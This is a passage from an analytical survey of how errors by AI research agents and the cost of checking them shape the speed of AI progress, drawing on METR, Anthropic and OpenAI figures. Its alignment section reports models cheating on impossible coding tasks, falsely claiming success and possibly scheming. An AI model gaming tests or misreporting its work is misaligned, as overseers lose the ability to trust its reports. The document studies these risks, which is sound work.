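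Precision can be much better when an expert chooses the papers and verifies each finding. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, had AI check a few dozen papers in his own areas of mathematics. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. With so few findings, the exact 95% confidence interval for precision extends down to 48%. He could settle each case by working through a proof, and one of the papers was his own. An astrophysicist has no such test for whether a simulation matches observations well enough.

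Authors can also use a checker before they publish, when a false alarm wastes only their own time. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) compares 656 mathematics preprints posted before August 2026 with 137 posted in August and September. The share with a major error, one that meant reworking a central claim, fell from 5.95% to 1.46%. Many mathematicians now run drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may explain the drop. But 1.46% of 137 is only two papers, and the comparison can't rule out other causes.

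### Errors of design and interpretation

Rerunning the code doesn't catch the error when the experiment itself is at fault. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer built into the research system reran the code for five drafts written by agents and reproduced the reported numbers in all of them. Four of the five still needed major revision. One draft audited labels against a ground truth taken from the same database as the labels. Another opened its abstract with the largest of four estimates. In a third, scrambled inputs changed the outcome as much as the real ones did, but the abstract reported the effect without the qualification the agent's own rules required.

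The reviewer did notice these problems, and the agents then rewrote their abstracts and added experiments they had planned but left out. The third paper now said that the effect "was not established". As in Kirgis and colleagues' study, revision made the paper more honest, but it still had no finding.

Errors of interpretation were also common among the 936 agents. In 68% of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, the agents treated that result as proof that no effect existed, although a small experiment can easily miss a real one. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Every point on that plot could match the logs, so a checker would have to ask what the numbers measured. *Beyond the Text* lists such flawed assumptions among the things that its comparison of papers with code can't detect.

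A study that asks a poorly chosen question may contain no error for a reviewer to flag. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies of continual learning, in which a model learns new tasks without forgetting old ones, with 166 human papers from major conferences. The human researchers proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline in 76% of their papers, while the agents did so in 11% of their studies. Most of the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and stopped there. The comparison favors the humans, because conferences had already selected the human papers and tend to reward new methods.

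Checking is cheap when the files already contain the evidence. A program can compare a reported number with a log, and a model can compare a described method with the code, for cents or a few dollars. These checks can reveal a missing run, a leaked answer key or a correction term that the code never applies. For a weak baseline or an untested explanation, the necessary evidence doesn't exist yet. An AI reviewer can read the paper for a few cents and may suspect the problem, but someone then has to run the missing experiment, which can cost as much as the original research.

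## How error rates and checking costs affect the speed of progress

How much errors slow research down depends on how often agents are right, how reliably a checker can tell whether they are right, and how much time and money each attempt and each check takes. An agent that is usually wrong can still be useful if its results are quick and inexpensive to check. Needing a week of an expert's time for every result can make an agent slow to use even if it is usually right.

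### The price of a correct result

Let *p* be the share of an agent's results that are correct. A checker accepts a share *s* of the correct results and a share *f* of the wrong ones, so *f* is one minus the checker's recall for wrong results. Producing a result takes *g* and checking it takes *v*, measured in money, computing time or expert hours.

Suppose the agent produces *N* results and the checker examines them all. The total cost is *N*(*g* + *v*), and the checker accepts *Nps* correct results. Dividing the cost by that number gives

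cost per accepted correct result = (g + v) / (ps)

The checker also accepts *N*(1 − *p*)*f* wrong results, so

share of accepted results that are wrong = (1 − p)f / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The table applies both formulas to a weak agent and a strong one, with *s* = 0.9 throughout. The numbers are illustrative.

| Agent's results that are correct (*p*) | Cost per accepted correct result | Accepted results that are wrong if *f* = 0.1 | Accepted results that are wrong if *f* = 0.2 |
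|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.6(*g* + *v*) | 31% | 47% |
| 70% | 1.6(*g* + *v*) | 4.5% | 8.7% |

With the same checker, the stronger agent's correct results cost less than a third as much, and far fewer wrong ones get through.

An *f* of 0.2 is realistic for some automatic checkers. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that the checkers supplied with benchmarks for agents that operate websites accepted more than 20% of the attempts that a newer checker judged to be failures, though the newer checker can also be wrong. In the experiments on catching research errors, *f* ranged from about 0.01 for planted errors in economics papers to about 0.3 for referees that saw only the text.

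If agents' work becomes almost free, *g* becomes negligible and a correct result costs *v*/(*ps*), so the weak agent still needs 5.6 checks per correct result. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the cost of automating work will keep falling while slow feedback and scarce expertise raise the cost of verifying it. It also predicts that companies will respond by using unchecked work instead of slowing down.

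Not checking an agent's results can be a sensible choice and still let more errors through. Suppose the agent is right with probability *p*, a check costs *v* and misses a fraction *f* of wrong results, and each wrong result that someone relies on does damage *d*. Ignoring the correct results that the checker rejects, a check is worth its cost when (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*d* is greater than *v*. If *d* is ten times *v* and *f* is 0.1, checking an agent that is right 70% of the time prevents damage worth 2.7 times the cost of the check. Checking an agent that is right 90% of the time prevents only 0.9 times the cost, so a company saves money by not checking. But 10% of the results it uses are then wrong, compared with 4.5% when it checked the worse agent.

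### The bottleneck

Suppose a research group spends 80% of its time producing results and 20% checking them. Agents make production 20 times faster, but checking takes as long as before. Work that took 100 days now takes 80/20 + 20 = 24 days, so the group is about 4.2 times faster. If checking also becomes five times faster, the work takes 80/20 + 20/5 = 8 days, and the group is 12.5 times faster.

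This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share *a* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest doesn't change, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

Even instant production would make this group only five times faster, because the 20 days of checking would remain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that human code review became a bottleneck at the company once agents helped staff produce more code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. In the example, checking grows from 20% of the group's time to 83%.

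The calculation so far assumes that agents are right as often as the people they replace. Suppose people got 70% of their results right and agents get 20%. Each accepted correct result then takes 3.5 times as many attempts, and someone has to check them all. Production takes 14 days and checking takes 70, so the group is only 1.2 times faster than without agents. The share of accepted results that are wrong also rises from 4.5% to 31%. Making checking five times faster would raise the speedup to 3.6 times.

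Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the researchers behind the shadow evaluations, use Amdahl's law in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that if many bottlenecks are hard to remove, making some parts of research a hundred times faster would speed up the whole only a little. The overall speedup depends on *a*. It would be about 2 if those parts were half of the work, 4.8 if they were 80%, and 50 if they were 99%.

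Nobody has a good measurement of *a*. Epoch AI rated how far AI automates each of its sixty-odd research tasks on a scale from 0 to 5, but calls the ratings "quite subjective". A count of automated tasks also doesn't show how much time each one takes, and some human tasks, such as writing memos, may be unnecessary when AI does the research.

### How errors could slow progress

In machine learning, a failed attempt often uses up scarce computing power. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026), which is about agents that design data systems, describes how benchmark runs can make one attempt take hours and a whole project take weeks. If a company has an amount *C* of computing power for research, and *g* and *v* are in the same units, it can get at most *Cps*/(*g* + *v*) accepted correct results. This limit rises if agents are right more often, but not if they just write code faster.

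Forecasters who take very rapid progress seriously accept this constraint. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), improvements in coding automation matter less as computing power for experiments runs short. The fastest scenarios depend on research taste, the ability to choose and interpret experiments so that researchers learn more from each one. The agents in the shadow evaluations failed mostly because they lacked research taste. On this model, their errors of judgment would slow progress more than their coding errors.

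*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) offers some evidence that experiments don't increase in proportion to agent activity. Token use per OpenAI researcher rose to 124 times its earlier level, while the number of experiments per researcher rose by only about 60%. This is consistent with a shortage of computing power, but the figures don't show how many experiments failed or whether each experiment became more informative.

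Silent errors can also spoil the work that builds on them. If a project relies on ten accepted results with independent errors, the chance that all ten are right is 63% when 4.5% of accepted results are wrong, and 2.5% when 31% are wrong. These figures somewhat overstate the damage, because a project can survive an error in a minor result, and a later experiment may expose the mistake.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) explains why automation could make such errors harder to control. Agents produce more work that needs review, and people who stop doing hands-on research may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Faster progress also makes each decision more consequential. But agents leave fuller records than people do, companies can monitor them continuously, and future agents may make fewer errors than people. The paper proposes that companies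 measure how often review misses errors, since little data exists on this.

Expert attention is also limited. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, but that few people gain much more from 30 or 40. He adds that hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He also expects similar models to try similar solutions, so adding agents brings more repetition. He concludes that progress will look more linear than exponential.

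Better coordination could ease this limit. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that methods for dividing up research and combining the results have usually improved fast enough. But they may not keep up if automation makes the supply of research labor grow extremely quickly.

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) extrapolates to a much larger shortage, in which the gap between what agents produce and what people can verify could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. This assumes that agents' time horizons double every four to seven months while human checking capacity stays constant. But a time horizon measures the length of the tasks agents can complete, not how much of their work needs checking. The calculation also leaves out AI checkers, whose costs have fallen quickly.

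### How research could advance despite errors

Many wrong attempts do little harm if someone can recognize the right one. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) compares automated research to fuzz testing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of odd inputs to find one that crashes it. If each of an agent's ideas independently has a 2% chance of working, there is an 87% chance that at least one in a hundred will work.

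But running many attempts works only if the checker's false acceptances are much rarer than real successes. With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the checker would accept an average of 1.8 good ideas from the hundred, along with 9.8 bad ones. With *f* = 0.001, it would accept only about 0.1 bad ones.

Software often comes close to meeting this condition. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt describes agents that write a set of tests and then keep fixing a program until it passes them. Bad decisions along the way usually don't make the project fail. In his 2026 trials, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects.

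AI agents made between a few days' and just over a week's progress on a hard AI research task that was easy to check. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and they spent a lot of time waiting for runs. Easy checking therefore wasn't enough when good ideas were rare. Greenblatt adds that most machine learning research at AI companies takes substantial resources to check or needs judgment, so if agents excelled only at easily checked tasks, other work would soon limit companies' progress.

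Researchers expected a similar divide two years earlier. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D* and concluded that debugging would be easier to automate because a fix is easier to verify, while analyzing results would be harder, partly because it requires high reliability.

In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives a different reason to expect fast progress. He argues that AI mostly advances when people enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Even uncreative agents could do much of this. Errors matter less in this kind of work because a change that breaks the system usually lowers its scores. Clark sees a more than 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

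However, scores aren't a complete safeguard. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Lambert notes that companies buy training data that closely resembles popular benchmarks, so a higher score may not reflect a general improvement, and that a model with lower loss isn't always more useful. *AI as Normal Technology* accepts that agents can make quick progress on easily measured goals such as efficiency, but doubts that this will lead to explosive progress overall.

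Companies can also catch an error when they try a finding from a small experiment at a larger scale. If the weak agent's accepted results went through a second, independent test with the same *s* and *f*, the share of wrong ones would fall from 31% to 4.7%. Anthropic reports one case in which agents beat human researchers in a small experiment, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

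Large runs don't test each finding thoroughly, because a company can't afford a separate run for every one and may try many changes together. If 20 changes each have a 4.5% chance of being useless, the chance that at least one is useless is about 60%, and the new model may still beat the old one. Keeping a useless change mostly wastes effort. Wrongly rejected ideas are harder to recover, because they never reach the larger run. Nobody would retest a useful technique that an agent had dropped because of its own bug, as Grok 4.5 did with row normalization.

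Automation could also remove much of the checking bottleneck. Anthropic's engineers missed the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, and the company estimates that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them. AI can help build checkers too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, an agent starting from a blank prompt designed a checker about 70% as good as a human expert's in 5% of the time.

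Training agents on a checker's verdicts, as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* suggests, could raise *p* itself, but it would also reward any wrong results that the checker accepts.

Adding more AI checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two independent checks each accept 10% of wrong results, 1% would pass both, but 10% would still pass if both checks missed the same errors. Researchers quoted by MIT Sloan call using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut" for this reason. A better checker also can't avoid the work of running a missing experiment, unless it finds a smaller one that would settle the question.

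### What the forecasts assume

The case for explosive progress relies on a feedback loop. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how AI that can do every task in AI research might build more capable AI, which would then do the research better. AI 2027, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, estimated that AI able to automate all research engineering would make AI research about 5 times faster, and that AI able to replace the best researchers would make it about 25 times faster.

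By Amdahl's law, a 25-fold speedup is possible only if at most 4% of the original work doesn't speed up. AI 2027 meets this condition by assuming that AI will outperform people at all of AI research, including judgment and the interpretation of results. Greenblatt defended the forecast's logic in a reply to Lambert, though he expected the engineering stage to bring a speedup of about 3 instead of 5. He noted that the forecast allows for about five years of research at human speed between the two stages. Agents' current errors of judgment are therefore compatible with AI 2027, but if those errors persist, the larger speedup will arrive later or not at all.

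Some sceptical arguments would still apply even if agents stopped making errors. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His main reason is diminishing returns, since each further improvement takes more resources to find. Lower error rates would reduce the resources research needs, but returns would still diminish. Lambert's argument and Kapoor and Narayanan's depend more on agents' poor judgment and need for human supervision, so both would be weaker if agents' judgment improved or they needed less supervision.

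Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Today's errors also haven't prevented a speedup. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) cites METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. It argues that research work must have sped up by more than that, because AI assistance doesn't directly supply more chips.

Dean Ball's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional, starts from Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate that each leading company makes its AI about 400% more efficient every year. Ball considers whether ten times as many researchers could raise this to 4,000%, but thinks 800% or even 480% more likely. He found agents unreliable on experiments lasting several days and poor at generating hypotheses. But a good researcher could still use them to test many variations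 of a promising idea. The researcher's judgment would make up for some of the agents' errors, although each variation would still need computing power.

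## Evidence from inside AI companies

By the available measures, progress has sped up at the AI companies that use agents most, which suggests that agents save more time than their errors waste. The size of the speedup and the agents' contribution to it are far less certain, and most of the best evidence is secret.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's investigation in detail. A small team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and did about as much work as two and a half full-time employees would have. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free model use for the work.

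METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprising if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR's main analysis found that AECI scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty within that analysis. Other ways of analyzing the same benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

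The estimate also depends on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no lasting change of pace, but he argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well. In that case, part of the apparent acceleration was a one-time gain.

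METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the rate without that extra help would have been 1.18. AI would then have made progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9/1.18). For the 1.4 estimate, the same calculation gives 1.3. Both figures exclude any help Anthropic's staff already got from AI in 2024 and early 2025.

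Reasoning models, rather than AI agents, could plausibly explain why Anthropic's rate of progress doubled in late 2025. A comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started in 2024, points out that OpenAI's rate also roughly doubled, in 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models that year, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Agents were too weak at the time to explain the change. Anthropic's rate doubled only once, so it may have been getting the same benefit later than OpenAI did.

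Epoch AI found some support for the idea that reinforcement learning drove the earlier acceleration. Its fourth metric, based on a test that gives models no outside tools and five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions.

METR saw evidence that might settle the matter, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of this material was ambiguous even to researchers at METR and Anthropic. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so they are unlikely to have simply confirmed what they already believed.

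*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The missing analysis of bottlenecks is the most important omission here, because outsiders can't see whether METR considered errors and checking in detail, or how much time they take. Anthropic also canceled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

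METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Any speedup from agents came while people were still closely involved.

### The August risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that the speedup from AI was significant but less than twofold, according to Benzinga (2026). The company had become less confident in this estimate because models scored so high on its most concrete tests that the tests no longer registered improvements.

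The private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under 2, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

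METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. With estimates this uncertain, a company can't reliably tell 1.97 from 2, so a threshold near 2 is hard to enforce.

Earlier evidence was weaker. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low, although METR agreed with the claim on other grounds. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered nearly uninformative because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

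### What Anthropic's figures measure

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, contains more of Anthropic's internal data. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

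In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to define more precisely the speedup it believes in, and says Anthropic could reasonably drop such surveys if it thinks they reveal little.

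Anthropic reports eight times as much code and its staff report four times as much output, while METR estimates twice the rate of progress. These figures cover different periods and use different baselines, but the gains should shrink from code to output to progress if coding is only part of research and some of the output is wrong or unnecessary. How much of the shrinkage comes from errors can't be determined from these figures, because scarce computing power and diminishing returns would have the same effect.

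Anthropic's most direct figure on reliability is the share of coding sessions in which Claude clearly succeeded without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, this share reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude also judged whether the sessions succeeded, and it could easily have missed silent errors that the user never noticed.

"Open-ended" also means something different here than in the shadow evaluations. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of two or three days. Claude had to work out how to find the cause, but it was easy to check whether the jobs still crashed.

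Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment on 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher was about to go off course. A model was shown the earlier work and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier.

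These were all moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. On another 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a share *x* of a researcher's decisions are poor ones, the model would win on average

0.64x + 0.20(1 − x)

of the time. That exceeds one half only if *x* is above about 68%. Unless researchers go wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions, replacing their choices with the model's would probably make research worse. A researcher who asks for a second opinion could still benefit, if they can recognize the better suggestion.

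### Human attention

Anthropic's staff can't closely read everything their agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read all of their agents' output. Employees have built tools to monitor the agents in response, and hiring managers now put more weight on judgment.

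According to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), about 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. This is good evidence that human attention is scarce, but not that errors are the reason, since an agent may be waiting for a correction, for permission or for its next task. An idle agent also costs little compared with an idle researcher, and *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

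Comments from Anthropic staff are mixed. One employee said that models now implement and test people's ideas about ten times faster. Another described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". In earlier interviews in Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, some employees worried that they were losing the skills needed to write and criticize code. Anthropic chose which remarks to publish, so the remarks can't show how common these experiences are.

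### OpenAI's account

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

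OpenAI's research organization was then running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human working day. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) cautions that this figure measures running time, not discoveries or productivity. Eight hours spent on a worthless experiment add as much to the total as eight hours spent on a useful one. OpenAI doubts that the overall pace of progress will keep up with such measures.

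November figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) show that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Some researchers' agents used up to $23,000 of computing a day. By comparison, Kirgis and colleagues gave each of their agents $3,000 in model credits for a six-day project.

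The 75% failure rate is an exception to the pattern in earlier sections, where agents did well at engineering and badly at judgment. Engineering at a leading company can be much harder than getting a small experiment to run. The 46% is also low compared with METR's time horizons. The best public models complete half of METR's newer tasks at lengths of up to 27 hours. OpenAI counted work done without help on its own projects, which may come with vaguer instructions and more background to learn.

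### The record of pretraining loss

Most measures of progress depend on benchmarks, which models eventually saturate. In November 2026, OpenAI published a different measure, its record of pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text one token at a time. Its loss on a text of *N* tokens is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. A model that gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next has a lower loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. In Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explains that he published the record, despite its value to competitors, as a first step toward shared safety standards.

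In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's code. They fitted two straight lines and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

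This is strong evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved faster, but it doesn't show why. More computing power, better data and better methods all reduce the loss, whether they come from people or agents. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the simplest explanation involves no speedup from agents. For about two years, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. Once OpenAI solved the problems, it could also use the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime.

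To see how large this effect could be, suppose a company's researchers find improvements each year that would lower the loss by 0.05, but for two years a fault in large training runs keeps the company from using them. In the third year they fix the fault and apply all three years' improvements at once. The loss falls by 0.15 in that one year, although the researchers worked at the same speed throughout.

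Pretraining loss also leaves out much of recent progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and gave this omission as a limitation of the measure.

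OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in 2026, but two capability indexes stayed on theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis for this gap, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output. Until someone tests this, a sevenfold change in the loss trend can't be taken as a sevenfold change in how fast models become more capable.

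OpenAI's loss record doesn't include how much computing power each model used or when researchers found each improvement, so outsiders can't use it to separate the causes. It also doesn't include which improvements agents found, or how much longer people would have taken without agents, so outsiders can't use it to credit agents. Pachocki expects that AI could contribute to a burst of advances in pretraining methods as early as 2027, which suggests that he doesn't think agents have produced one yet.

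### How unreliable agents can speed up research

An agent that would rarely get every task in a paper right on its own can still save a researcher time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and the agent completes it 46% of the time. The researcher spends half an hour describing the task and checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent fails. The average time is then 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours, so the researcher works about 1.4 times as fast.

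If the agent succeeds with probability *p* on a task that takes a person *t* hours, it saves time on average when describing the task and checking the result take less than *pt* hours. Here the limit is about 1.4 hours.

There is good evidence that people still choose the research questions. Anthropic and OpenAI both say so, and METR's finding about autonomous contributions is consistent with this. When people choose the questions, agents avoid much of the work they did worst in the shadow evaluations, where they had to decide what would count as an answer and when to start again.

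There is also good evidence that agents excel when the work has a clear metric. Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up code that trains a small model, without breaking the code's correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Neither company has published what share of its research has such a metric, so the claim that this kind of work explains much of the overall acceleration is an inference.

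Anthropic says that people are still better than agents at deciding which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end, and OpenAI says that people judge which results to pursue. Neither company has published how often staff reject an agent's result, or how often a wrong one gets through. This filtering probably explains part of the difference between the companies' progress and the results of audits of autonomous papers, but nobody outside the companies can measure how much.

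Errors may still be slowing progress, since Anthropic might have sped up more with reliable agents. Some productivity figures would count an agent's unnoticed mistake as time saved, because the researcher doesn't spend three hours redoing the task. AECI is less prone to this problem because it scores the finished models, and an error that makes a model less capable should lower its score. However, AECI would not detect an error that changes how a model behaves without affecting its benchmark results.

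## Errors in automated alignment research

Errors that leave benchmark scores unchanged matter most in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. If an agent wrongly concludes that a new optimizer speeds up training, someone may notice, because the next large run will probably be no faster. But if it wrongly concludes that a training method stops a model from deceiving people, the model may still pass every honesty test the agent runs, in which case the tests won't reveal the mistake.

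Errors that make a model look safe will also tend to survive more often than errors that make it look dangerous. Researchers do more work when a result suggests danger, and that work may expose the mistake, but a reassuring result gives them a reason to stop looking.

Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that evaluation problems can slow the automation of capabilities research too, so people will put a lot of effort into solving them. But he thinks the solutions may come too late for alignment, where mistakes may also have higher stakes. A commenter on the essay on the forum LessWrong adds that capabilities research can ultimately rely on objective measures such as revenue, while alignment research depends on fallible human judgment. Developers who fail to make an AI more capable can also try again.

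### How errors could mislead without sabotage

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, develops this concern into a full argument. It starts from a common plan for making very capable AI safe. In this plan, researchers build an agent and confirm that it isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). They then use it to help study its successor and repeat the process, with agents doing more of the research each time.

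For each successor, the researchers need an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor is scheming. To justify deployment, this estimate must be both low and calibrated. Calibrated means that, of many agents given a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred is scheming.

Making this estimate involves tasks that Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise and fuzzy, meaning that they have no clear criteria for success and that human judgment about them is systematically flawed. Recognizing a bus in a photo is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people can tell whether the answer is right. It is much harder to judge from an honesty test how a model would behave in situations too dangerous to test, or to combine many studies whose errors may be related. An agent that learns these harder tasks from human feedback will also learn people's mistakes.

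Human researchers also make these mistakes, but the paper gives four reasons why agents' errors may be harder to catch. One is that training on human feedback mostly removes the errors that reviewers notice. Suppose an agent makes ten errors that reviewers each have a 90% chance of catching and ten that they each have a 10% chance of catching. Before training, reviewers catch ten of the twenty on average and miss ten. Training then removes 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, which leaves one error of the first kind and nine of the second. Reviewers now catch 1.8 errors on average and miss 8.2.

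The errors people catch have fallen by 82%, but the errors they miss have fallen by only 18%, so the agent seems to have improved far more than it has. In this example the agent is still somewhat safer than before, but it becomes more dangerous if people respond by checking its work less or relying on it more.

Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Later, alignment research may depend on arguments that people can't follow. Agents that share weights and training data may also be more likely to make the same mistakes as each other than separate human researchers are.

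In most sciences, later experiments expose bad judgments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travel through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until new experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not be able to correct their mistakes this way, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do these tasks reliably the first time, and that nobody yet knows how to train them to.

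These errors can occur without sabotage by the agents. The paper does not cover sabotage, or cases where researchers fail to find a solution and know it. Even if every study were correct, the overall assessment would still be wrong if it treated related evidence as independent.

The argument shows how such a failure could happen, but not how likely it is. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People caught these errors, so the figures don't show how many errors reviewers miss. The paper also has no experiment comparing how well reviewers catch errors in alignment research by agents and by people.

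### When ten studies are worth little more than one

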